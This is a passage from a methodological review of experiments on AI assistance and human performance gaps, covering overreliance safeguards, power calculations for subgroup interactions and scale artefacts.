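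Experience with AI did not predict who gained in Kenya either. In a planned comparison of owners who used ChatGPT at least once a week with the rest, Otis and colleagues found no significant difference in the adviser's effect (p = 0.52). It is unclear how experienced these owners were, because the appendix lists 36% of them as weekly users, while MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any similar tool, and both figures can't be right.

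Past performance is a better moderator than years of experience if researchers average it over several months. The Kenya study measured past performance with three surveys. The Alibaba study used only four weeks of chats, about 15% of which received a rating, so luck had more influence on which group an agent was placed in.

### Finished work and advice

Otis et al. and Roldán-Monés explain these opposite results in similar ways. When AI supplies finished work that is mostly correct, such as a reply to a customer, weak and strong workers can use the same text, and the weak gain more because they started lower. When AI supplies advice, users must choose which advice to follow and then carry it out, and strong workers do both better.

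Suppose an AI adviser gives good suggestions 40% of the time. Following a good one raises profit by 10%, and following a bad one lowers it by 10%. An owner who picks at random loses 2% on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10), while one who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6%. If 90% of the suggestions were good, even the owner who picked at random would gain 8%. Under this explanation, the gap should widen only when the advice is mixed in quality and some people are better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

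The gap between weak and strong performers narrowed in the customer-support, writing and consulting studies, and in the experiment in Argentina by Cruces and colleagues. In all four, the AI provided text that people could use with little change. Business owners and debaters had to do more with what the AI gave them. Still, the debaters without scholarships improved significantly in one category, the clarity of their position, which Roldán-Monés links more to the structure of a speech than to its content. A well-organised outline is perhaps the easiest thing to take from a chatbot unchanged.

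Other results fit less well:

- Support agents did better than before even when technical failures interrupted the assistant, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret this as learning, so weaker agents did more than pass on finished text.
- At Alibaba, the best agents were hardly better than the weakest at sorting suggestions. They used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the customer's problem and 15.5% of those that didn't. The lowest-rated agents used 40.4% and 37.0%.
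- The AI that judged photographs for Caplin and colleagues gave advice that people could accept or reject, yet less skilled people gained more from it.
- *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a finding by Cao and Bhatia that AI encouraged people to start businesses most strongly when they lacked management experience or advanced business education. Starting a business is as open-ended as running one, although it is not the same as succeeding.
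- Application essays are finished products, but *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a study of 81,663 applications to a selective American university, links AI use to larger drops in predicted admission among poorer applicants. This is a correlation, and it compares applicants by income, not by writing skill.

Whether AI helps weaker users may depend on whether following it without much thought beats what they would otherwise do. In the photograph task, the AI was more accurate than nearly everyone working alone, so a weak judge who always accepted its estimate would have done well. In Kenya, weak owners who followed the advice they found most appealing apparently did worse than they would have on their own. The outcome depends on how good the AI is at the task as well as on whether it gives advice or finished work.

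### How to test the explanation

The existing studies can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the studies that provided finished work differ from the studies that provided advice in too many other ways. The advice studies involved harder tasks, and in Kenya people wrote their own questions. An experiment that does distinguish between them could use simulated businesses, where researchers know what every decision would earn and bad advice doesn't reduce anyone's income.

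1. Recruit real business owners and record their profits over several months. Also ask them to rate a set of good and bad suggestions for invented businesses, as a direct measure of how well they sort advice.
2. Give everyone the same set of problems, half of them easy and half hard, judged by how well other owners solve them without AI.
3. Randomly assign owners to no AI, one finished plan, a list of five good suggestions, or a list that mixes good and bad ones. Include the finished plan in both lists, and make it equally good for easy and hard problems.
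4. Give a random half of the owners with AI a prepared question to send. Let the others write their own, with an AI that answers freely in the same format.
5. Calculate the gap change between strong and weak owners in each condition.

| If the gap widens because of | It should widen most |
|---|---|
| Differences in sorting advice | With the mixed list, on both easy and hard problems |
| Difficulty of the task | On hard problems, with a finished plan as well as with a list |
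| What people ask | When owners write their own questions |

More than one of these explanations may be true. If the result comes from differences in how well owners tell good advice from bad, owners who rated the suggestions accurately in step 1 should lose less from the mixed list, whatever their past profits.

A simulation can't show whether weak owners also carry out good advice badly. To test this, researchers could return to real businesses and give every owner an AI adviser. For a random half of the owners, an experienced consultant who knows the business would pick one of the AI's suggestions. The other half would choose for themselves. If weak owners do much better when the consultant chooses, their main difficulty was choosing. If they still do badly while strong owners profit from the consultant's choices, they more likely struggle to carry out the advice.

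## Testing whether a safeguard helps the people who need it

Some of the Kenyan business owners did worse with an AI adviser, perhaps because they followed advice that didn't suit their firms. A *safeguard*, such as a pause before the AI's answer appears or a lesson in checking its answers, could help. But if the safeguard requires people to think, it may mainly help those who would have done so anyway.

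The table adds two safeguards to the imaginary assistant A, which helps careful reasoners and harms everyone else. One makes users pause and write down their own answer first. The other corrects some of the AI's mistakes before users see them.

| | No AI | Assistant A | A with a pause | A with corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoners | 70 | 80 | 88 | 81 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 45 | 46 | 53 |
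| Average | 60 | 62.5 | 67 | 67 |
| Gap | 20 | 35 | 42 | 28 |

Both safeguards raise the average by 4.5 points. The pause adds 8 points for careful reasoners but only 1 for everyone else, who still do worse than with no AI. The corrections add 1 point for careful reasoners and 8 for everyone else.

Researchers have to randomise the safeguard itself to find such differences. In the regression, T is then 1 for people whose assistant has the safeguard and 0 for people whose assistant doesn't. The interaction d is the amount by which the safeguard changes the gap, and it is +7 for the pause and −7 for the corrections. A third group with no AI shows whether the safeguard has removed the harm or only reduced it.

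### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, seem to have been the first to check a safeguard against AI errors in this way. They borrowed *cognitive forcing functions* from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to add, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

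Two designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also warned people when the AI was unsure. Three other designs were meant to make people think first:

- In "on demand", people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In "update", they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- In "wait", the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

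Each of the 199 participants worked under two randomly chosen conditions, which could include having no AI. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Over all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. This implies that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%.

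That loss of 5 points could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is right on 19/24 of meals, or about 79%. With a more accurate AI, people would lose more by rejecting good advice than they would gain by catching errors.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off because, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. But this is a correlation, and people who had caught the AI's mistakes had good reason to rate it lower.

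### How strong the subgroup evidence is

Buçinca and colleagues also looked for *intervention-generated inequality*, which occurs when a remedy mostly benefits people who are already better off. They split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire about need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thought. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong, first with immediate suggestions and then with forcing.

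| | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% (not significant) | 7 points |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% | 4 points |
| Got both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% (not significant) | 6 points |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people with a higher need for cognition more than people with a lower one. All three estimates agree with this, but the evidence is weak. They don't report a test of the difference between the groups. Their published statistics imply margins of error of about 21, 15 and 8 points for the three differences in the last column, so chance could explain each difference. People with a lower need for cognition also clearly got better at removing the right ingredient.

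The results also make it unclear which group needed the safeguard more. With immediate suggestions, people with a higher need for cognition followed the AI's errors more often, while those with a lower need made more mistakes of their own (38% compared with 16%). Forcing barely changed either figure. A pause can stop people from copying a wrong answer without giving them the knowledge to find the right one.

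People with a higher need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than immediate suggestions, while other people's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a lower need for cognition might accept, and benefit from, stricter designs. Nobody had tested this, and participants filled in the questionnaire after using one of their two designs.

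### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes a milder safeguard, which gives users only part of an explanation so that they have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestions came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

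People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites this result and one by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that prompting people to reflect helps some more than others. The result on explanations makes this pattern more plausible, but it concerns explanations in general, so it doesn't show that partial explanations widen the gap more than full ones do.

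In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a Microsoft Research project, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts meant to help people check longer AI work. They had 214 people review five writing tasks for which an AI had produced a plan and then a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what assumptions a step in the plan relied on, and another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to continue.

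People who examined assumptions overlooked the fewest errors. They overlooked significantly fewer than the group with the what-if question (p = 0.008), but not significantly fewer than the group with no prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that either prompt is better than none. People who answered both kinds of question rated them the most helpful, but were not significantly better at finding errors.

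Dropouts make even the favourable comparison uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished with no prompt and only 45 with the assumptions prompt. If the people who left were the least willing to make an effort, the rest might have caught more errors even without a prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the prompts' effects depended on traits such as need for cognition, open-mindedness and trust in AI. Adding these interactions did not significantly improve predictions of who would revise their rating of the AI's work (p = 0.08) or who would judge it accurately (p = 0.27). With only 45 to 60 people per group, the tests could have missed small or moderate differences.

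Their regression for accuracy has another problem. It ranks the assumptions group last, although that group came first in the raw results. They probably swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers. That mistake would not affect the test of interactions, but it would reverse the finding that open-minded people judged the AI's work less accurately.

### Training students and giving them ChatGPT

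Training is a different kind of safeguard because people can still use what they learned when they switch assistants. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) collaborated with OpenAI to randomise both training and access to AI among 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. The training was a short game that taught students to trace causes to effects, explain why a link should hold and say when it would not. Students not assigned to the training answered the same questions without lessons or feedback.

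The students then wrote up to 180 words on how to interest former students in the university's merchandise, and about half of them could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Trained graders who didn't know which group a student was in scored each answer from 1 to 5. Asirvatham and colleagues measured originality by how much a student's ideas differed from everyone else's, using software that compares the meanings of texts.

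| | Average quality | Originality compared with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.24 | |
| Training | 2.14 | +0.47 SD |
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | −0.05 SD (not significant) |
| Both | 3.04 | +0.47 SD |

ChatGPT raised quality by 0.86 points after adjustment for differences between the groups. The control group's average score was 2.24. Renda's *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas* instead compares the gain with a control score of 2.09, which is the regression's prediction for a student with zero on every control variable.

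The effects of ChatGPT and training were mostly additive. Students who had both wrote answers about as good as those of students with ChatGPT alone, and about as original as those of students with training alone. Their answers also showed more causal reasoning than the two effects would add up to. In particular, they were more likely to explain why an idea should work and to say when it might fail.

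It is less clear how much of this reasoning was the students' own. A language model scored it. The instructions also reminded trained students to use the skills from the game, so some may have passed that request on to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments". Asirvatham and colleagues more cautiously write that they cannot tell whether students learned anything or merely obtained better text. A test without ChatGPT would have helped settle this.

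Originality is also different from quality. Graders gave lower scores to answers that were less like the others, and Renda blames a marking scheme built around conventional answers. That may be right, but unusual suggestions can also be bad. Nobody tested which suggestions would sell more merchandise.

*Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham and colleagues, 2025) does not show whether training or ChatGPT helped weaker students more than stronger ones. The researchers had every student's admission score and school grades but used them only to adjust the averages. They registered three main hypotheses in advance, about the effects of training, ChatGPT and the two combined. None of these was about differences between kinds of student. The same data could show whether the effect of training among the 548 students with ChatGPT varied with their admission scores.

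Any such result would be less certain than a sample of 548 students suggests, because Asirvatham and colleagues assigned whole classes to the four groups, and there were only 13 classes. They calculated their margins of error as if there had been about 50 independent groups of students, which probably makes the margins too small. The effect of ChatGPT on quality, about one SD, is large enough to hold up with wider margins, but the small loss of quality from training may not be.

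### Whom each remedy is likely to reach

Friction in the interface, such as a pause or a required question, reaches everyone who uses the product, unless they can skip it or switch to another chatbot. It should work best for people who could judge an answer but wouldn't otherwise bother. Payment with feedback probably helps the same kind of people. It made Shaw and Nave's participants override wrong answers about twice as often. Neither friction nor payment with feedback does much for someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer.

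Training can supply some of that knowledge, but people have to attend and learn from it. The Bocconi students did the training in class under supervision. A voluntary course would probably attract people who are already careful, just as online practice programs are used most by motivated students. Even a compulsory course may help quick learners most.

More accurate answers ask nothing of users, so they can reach people who would ignore both a warning and a course. In the earlier example of people who copy the AI's answers and people who check them, a rise of 10 percentage points in the AI's accuracy adds 10 points for those who copy and 5 for those who check. In general,

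gain = rise in the AI's accuracy × (R − W)

where R and W are a user's scores when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The people who depend most on the AI gain most. But they don't become any better at reasoning without it, and could become worse if they stop practising.

Other changes to an AI's answers require effort from users. A tutor that gives hints instead of solutions leaves the work to the student, and most of the Tennessee students hardly used the one they were given. Researchers should therefore classify a remedy by what users have to do, as well as by whether it changes the AI, the interface or the user.

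### What an audit needs

An audit of a safeguard should measure the moderators before anyone uses the AI, then randomly assign people to no AI, AI alone or AI with the safeguard. It should also score cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong, to detect whether the safeguard merely makes people reject all advice.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a design that can detect this problem. Students received eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four sound and four flawed. In the main comparison, 64 students had to justify their choices in writing and 65 only had to choose. If writing a justification helps students judge suggestions, they should accept fewer flawed ones without rejecting many more of the sound ones. If it only makes accepting a suggestion more work, they should accept fewer of both kinds.

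Researchers should also record how many people of each kind leave the study or click through the safeguard without reading it. These may be the people the safeguard was meant to protect, so it is especially important to use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps them in the comparison.

### A rule for safeguards that widen the gap

When a safeguard raises the average but widens the gap, the decision should depend on the group that benefits least:

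1. If that group does worse with the safeguard than with the AI alone, don't impose the safeguard on it.
2. If the group does no worse than with the AI alone but still worse than without AI, use the safeguard for the people it helps. Give the others a different remedy, or no AI for this task.
3. If the group does at least as well as both with the AI alone and without AI, use the safeguard for everyone, and keep looking for something that helps this group more.

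In the third case, refusing the safeguard would deny one group a benefit without helping the other. The exception is when people compete for limited places, as in an entrance exam. Higher scores for one group then lower the other group's chances even if that group's scores stay the same, so the wider gap is itself a harm.

The pause in the invented example belongs to the second case. If everyone had the assistant with the pause, the average score would be 67. If only careful reasoners had it and everyone else had no AI, the average would be 69. Giving everyone else the corrected answers instead of no AI would raise it to 70.5. The last two policies need a test that can tell the groups apart, because a less careful person given the pause by mistake would score 4 points lower than with no AI.

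Because estimates are uncertain, researchers applying the rule should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, and accept that a group does "no worse" only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants with a lower need for cognition got both choices right on 25% of all meals with immediate suggestions and 21% with forcing. The published statistics imply a confidence interval from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so forcing would pass only if a loss of 12 points were acceptable.

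## Recruiting enough participants to compare groups

Many experiments on AI assistance have enough participants to estimate an average effect but too few to compare that effect between kinds of user. For example, Buçinca and colleagues had 199 participants and couldn't tell whether forcing people to think helped or harmed those who get less enjoyment from thinking.

### Why a comparison takes four or sixteen times as many people

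Suppose N people take part and half of them get AI. Let s be the SD of the outcome within each group. The average effect is the difference between two means, each based on N/2 people, so its standard error is

√(s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2)) = 2s/√N

The interaction is the difference between two such effects, so it combines four means. If both kinds are equally common, each mean comes from only N/4 people, and the standard error is

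√(4 × s²/(N/4)) = 4s/√N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect, and halving it takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times if the interaction is half as large as the average effect.

A study has 80% *power* if it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result when the effect is real. At the 5% level, this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 puts 80% of estimates beyond that point. N must then be (5.6s/effect)² to detect an average effect and (11.2s/interaction)² to detect an interaction between equal groups.

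| What the study estimates | True size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.2 SD | 784 |
| Difference between equal groups | 0.4 SD | 784 |
| Difference between equal groups | 0.2 SD | 3,136 |
| Difference between equal groups | 0.1 SD | 12,544 |
| Difference when one group is a tenth of the sample | 0.2 SD | about 8,700 |

For the study of 1,174 people in Argentina, the formula gives a standard error of 0.117 SD for the unaided gap, close to the value of about 0.12 that the published result implies.

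The factor of sixteen comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), which assumes that interactions are typically half the size of average effects. In a 2023 follow-up, Gelman shows how the factor changes with the relative size of the interaction. If a treatment adds 15 points in one group and 25 in the other, the factor is 16. With effects of 10 and 30 it is 4, and with effects of 0 and 40 the interaction needs no more people than the average effect. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) puts the factor at 100 or more for interactions smaller than a fifth of the average effect.

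Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) found in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* that a study with just enough participants for 80% power to detect the average effect has 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size. For an interaction half that size, the power is 10%. The few significant estimates of such an interaction will also be too large, because only an overestimate can reach significance. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true value.

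### Large crossings are easier to detect

When AI helps one of two equally sized groups and harms the other, the interaction (the difference between the two groups' effects) is at least twice the average effect. A study large enough to detect the average effect is then also large enough to detect the interaction.

Suppose the imaginary assistant A adds 10 points for careful reasoners and subtracts 5 for everyone else, and scores within each group have an SD of 20. Detecting the interaction, the 15-point difference between these two effects, requires about 220 people. Showing that the less careful group loses 5 points requires about 500 people from that group, or 1,000 in all. Detecting the average effect of 2.5 points requires about 2,000. A fairly small study could therefore show that the groups respond differently without showing that the assistant lowers either group's scores.

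### When one kind of user is rare

The standard error of the interaction is 2s/√(p(1 − p)N), where p is one group's share of the sample. It is smallest when the two groups are the same size. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, calculate that detecting a difference of 0.5 SD takes 512 people when the groups are equal and 1,418 when one group is a tenth of the sample.

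A wrong guess about p can leave a study with too little power. If a team plans for 20% of participants to be distrustful of AI and only 5% are, the study's power falls from 80% to about 33%. Researchers can protect against this with *quota sampling*, fixing the number of participants from each group in advance and turning people away once a group is full. As Reichmann and colleagues point out, this can delay a study and make the sample less representative. Researchers can still estimate the average effect by weighting each group's effect by its share of the population.

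Researchers can also use quotas to recruit as many people from a rare group as from a common one. Suppose the rare group makes up a tenth of the population and a team wants to detect a difference of 0.2 SD. The team could test 8,700 people without quotas, or screen about 15,700 to find 1,568 members of the rare group and test them alongside 1,568 others. If the screening questions take two minutes and the experiment takes an hour, the second plan is better because it takes less participant time overall.

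### Pretests and undivided scores

A pretest reduces the sample needed because it explains some of the differences between people that would otherwise count as noise. If the pretest correlates r with the outcome, the number of people needed falls by a fraction r². Simonsmeier and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.53 between knowledge before and after learning, which would reduce the sample by 28%. Averaging repeated measurements also reduces the sample needed. The interval that Otis and colleagues reported for the change in the gap in Kenya implies a standard error of about 0.11 SD, while the simple formula gives 0.16 for 640 people. They surveyed participants three times before the experiment and four times afterwards, which probably explains much of the difference.

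But a pretest may predict later scores much less well once people have AI. If everyone with AI copies its answers, the pretest reduces noise only in the control group, and the saving in participants falls to about 14%.

Researchers also need fewer participants if they use full questionnaire scores instead of splitting them into "high" and "low" halves. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender, gives an example in which splitting a score at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. Detecting a 0.2 SD difference in AI's effect between the two halves takes 3,136 people if researchers compare the halves, but only about 2,000 if they use the full scores and the effect changes steadily along the scale. Researchers should check that the change is steady by plotting the effect at several score levels.

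Using full scores doesn't remove measurement error. If only 70% of the variation in a questionnaire score reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise, the study needs about 43% more people than it would with a noise-free score. Lengthening the questionnaire to reduce the noise may be cheaper than recruiting them.

### Recruiting from the extremes

People who score near the middle of a scale add little information about whether AI's effect changes along that scale. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, simulated studies of 100 people with the same interaction and the same amount of noise. The interaction was detected in 74% of studies when both variables took only their extreme values, but in only 9% when most values lay near the middle. Recruiting people at the extremes would help less in an experiment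 on AI, because participants either have access to AI or don't, so researchers can spread out only the moderator.

*Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) reviews the practice of screening people and testing only the highest and lowest scorers. By the paper's formula, testing the top and bottom quarters cuts the 2,000 people in the last example to about 1,075, although the team would have to screen about 2,150 to find them. Dropping the middle scorers after everyone has taken part saves nothing and discards information.

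This design exaggerates correlations and other standardised effects because it makes the sample more varied than the population. Preacher (2015) advises against generalising these estimates to the population or using them in meta-analyses. The slope in raw units, such as test points per questionnaire point, doesn't have this bias.

The design also gives researchers no data on the middle of the range, where most users are. People at the extremes may be unusual in other ways too. *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples* cites a suggestion that people with very low scores on a questionnaire about schizophrenia-like traits may tend towards autistic traits, which would make them a poor stand-in for the general population. Similarly, people who report no trust at all in AI may have strong political or professional objections to it, and may not behave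 like people who are merely cautious.

### Many problems per person

Caplin and colleagues showed each person some photographs with AI assistance and some without. If a computer randomly chooses which problems come with AI, each person serves as their own control, so differences in general skill cancel out. For two equal groups totaling N people, the standard error of the interaction (the difference between the groups in AI's average effect) is 2√(v/N), where v is the variance within each group of a person's score with AI minus their score without it.

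Suppose people get about 60% of problems right, their underlying skill has an SD of 15 percentage points, and AI's effect on their scores has an SD of 10 points. A team wants to detect a 5-point difference in that effect between two groups. If half the participants have AI on all 80 problems and half have it on none, the team needs about 1,270 people. If everyone has AI on a random 40 of the 80, the team needs only about 260. In that design v, the variance of people's measured effects, is about 209, with 100 from real differences in AI's effect and 109 from chance. Adding problems would reduce only the chance part, so the team would still need at least about 125 people.

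This design can't measure how using AI affects later unaided reasoning, because every participant has used it. People may also apply what they learn from the AI on one problem to the next, or become less willing to try on the problems without it, and either would distort the comparison. Researchers also have to avoid counting each answer as if it came from a different person, a mistake Shaw and Nave seem to have made in one test.

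### Pooling studies

Four teams with 784 participants each have 3,136 in total, which gives 80% power to detect an interaction of 0.2 SD if the interaction is the same in every study. But it may vary, since the teams may use different tasks and AI models. If the true interaction varies between studies with an SD of 0.1, the power to detect an average interaction of 0.2 SD falls to about 63%. Adding participants to the same four studies would help only up to a point, because it reduces sampling error but not the error from variation between studies, while adding more studies would reduce both.

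Pooling results across studies works best when teams agree beforehand to use the same moderators, questionnaires and outcomes. Each team should publish its interaction estimate and standard error, whether or not the result is significant. If teams publish only the striking interactions, the combined estimate will be precise but exaggerated.

### A trial that found no moderators

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI chatbots. The trial was too small to compare the two groups reliably even on its main outcome. It was planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were 7% without AI and 5% with it.

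They tested for moderators on only one task, growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the others. On that task, 55% succeeded without AI and 69% with it. Their subgroup analysis "did not identify effect moderators". The table shows, for three characteristics, how much each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds ratio for AI, which measures AI's effect on success. A value of 1 means no change.

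| Moderator | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Experience with AI | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |

The estimate for reasoning is close to 1, which might suggest that AI helped strong and weak reasoners equally. The next table shows what each end of the interval would mean, given the trial's overall effect and its estimate of how strongly reasoning predicted success without AI.

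| Chance of success | One SD below the sample's average | One SD above |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 39% | 71% |
| With AI, if the true value is 2.27 | 33% | 91% |
| With AI, if the true value is 0.39 | 74% | 63% |

In the second row, AI harms weaker reasoners and helps stronger ones, and in the third it does the reverse. The trial can't exclude either possibility. It had 80% power only if the odds ratio for AI changed by a factor of at least about 3.5 per SD of reasoning, or about 2.7 for either kind of experience.

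*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that tests with so little power can give a false sense of consistency. To claim that AI affects two groups about equally, researchers need a confidence interval that lies wholly inside a limit set in advance, just as they do to claim that a safeguard leaves a group no worse off.

### Who is missing

The 127 people who took the reasoning test in Hong and colleagues' trial averaged about 115, on a scale where the general population averages 100. The "weaker" reasoners in the table, one SD below the sample's average, scored about 102, which is still slightly better than the average person. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 15 participants scored below 100.

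Recruitment explains much of this. Hong and colleagues advertised at universities around Boston, among other places, and asked people to attend four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks, which few people with full-time jobs could have done. About 81% of participants were undergraduates, and nearly 90% studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

Online panels reach older people and people without degrees, but only those who choose to do tasks on a screen for small payments. People who read with difficulty, have no reliable internet connection or dislike such tasks are less likely to join, and they may be the people AI affects most. Regular panel members may also have seen well-known reasoning puzzles before, which would make them look more careful than they are.

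Researchers can use statistical weighting to correct for a group that is underrepresented in a sample, but not for one that is missing. If 20% of the population reads poorly but only 2% of the sample does, they can count each of those participants ten times, but a handful of people will then determine much of the result.

A regression will still produce a prediction for people outside the sample's range. With a continuous moderator, the standard error of AI's estimated effect on someone whose score is x SDs from the sample's average is 2√(1 + x²)s/√N, which at three SDs is more than three times as large as at the average. This formula also assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the data. But AI might help people more the less they know, until they know too little to understand its answers. If the undergraduates in a study all know enough to understand the answers, extrapolating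 from their results could wrongly give the largest predicted gains to people who can't use the answers.

To study such users, researchers have to recruit in places such as adult education classes, job centres and workplaces with few graduates. They may need to read instructions aloud, lend devices and pay for travel. A short skill test at screening, with quotas for low scores, is more reliable than recruiting by education alone, because the less educated people who volunteer for a reasoning experiment may be unusually good at reasoning. The published results should show how many people scored at each level, so readers can see which users the study covers.

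## Telling real differences between groups from statistical artefacts

Even a large study with a varied sample can find a difference between kinds of user that comes only from how the researchers scored, sorted or tested them. Some of these artefacts bias results in a predictable direction. Ceiling effects and regression to the mean, for example, usually make AI appear to help weak users most.

### The same result on two scales

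Suppose strong users get 80% of questions right without AI and 90% with it, while weak users go from 50% to 65%. The gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 25. But researchers often analyse right and wrong answers with logistic regression, which uses *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
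| Strong users | 80% | 90% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Weak users | 50% | 65% | 15 | 0.62 |

In log-odds, strong users gain more and the gap widens. Both calculations are correct, but log-odds give more weight to a percentage point gained near 100% than to one gained near 50%. Strong users eliminated half their errors, while weak users eliminated only 30% of theirs.

Rohrer and Arslan argue in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that the better scale depends on the decision. In their simulated example, a mentoring programme cuts the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should mentor the on-site workers, because the drop in percentage points is larger for them, even though the effect in log-odds is larger for remote workers. Similarly, an employer who wants more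 correct answers should look at percentage points. Log-odds may better describe a change in underlying skill, but only if skill follows that scale. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting results on every scale that researchers could justify.

The choice of scale can also reverse a result in real data. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) describes American children's reading tests that were scored in two ways. During first grade, children in poverty fell further behind when the score was the number of correct answers, but caught up when it was an estimate of their ability.

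Cruces and colleagues report that in Argentina, AI assistance raised the share of people who found the root cause of the business problem from 49.5% to 84.1% among the less educated and from 64.7% to 88.1% among the more educated. The gap between the groups narrows by 11.2 percentage points, which is significant at the 5% level. It also narrows in log-odds, where the gains are 1.69 and 1.40, but the evidence on that scale is much weaker. The difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.29 if half of each group had the assistant, so chance could easily explain it.

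### Which interactions survive a change of scale

An interaction is *removable* if rescaling the scores without changing their order could make it disappear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) explains that such rescaling can remove any interaction except one that crosses. An interaction crosses, for example, when AI helps one group and harms another.

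An interaction also holds on any scale if the groups swap order. For example, if weak users go from 50 to 90 and strong users from 70 to 80, the weak users start lower and finish higher, so they must have gained more.

These rules apply when each group has a single value, such as its percentage of right answers. When each person has a score, researchers usually rescale the scores before averaging them, which can change even the sign of an effect. Suppose every business owner in a group would earn 100 without AI, but with AI half would earn 40 and half would earn 200. Average profit rises by 20%, but the average of log profit falls, so researchers studying firms should state which measure they mean.

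### Ceilings and floors

A test's ceiling, the highest score it allows, usually makes the gap between strong and weak users look narrower than it is. Suppose AI improves everyone's work by 10 points on a test with a maximum of 100. Without AI, half the strong users would score 85 and the other half 95. With it, they score 95 and 100, so their average gain is 7.5 points. Weak users, who score far below the maximum, gain the full 10. The measured gap shrinks by 2.5 points even though AI helped both groups equally.

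A floor has the opposite effect. If a test is so hard that weak users score close to zero with or without AI, only strong users can show a gain, and the gap between the two groups seems to widen.

Scores can also level off long before they reach the maximum. Von Hippel and Schuetze point out that accuracy on many tasks rises quickly with early practice and then more slowly. Beginners and experienced people may be on the same curve, but a regression that fits straight lines will show an interaction because the beginners are on the steeper part.

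Rescaling can't fix a ceiling effect, because everyone with full marks still has the same score. Researchers should try the test on people with access to AI, and add harder questions if many of them get everything right. They should also plot the scores and report how many people in each group got the highest or lowest possible score.

### Regression to the mean

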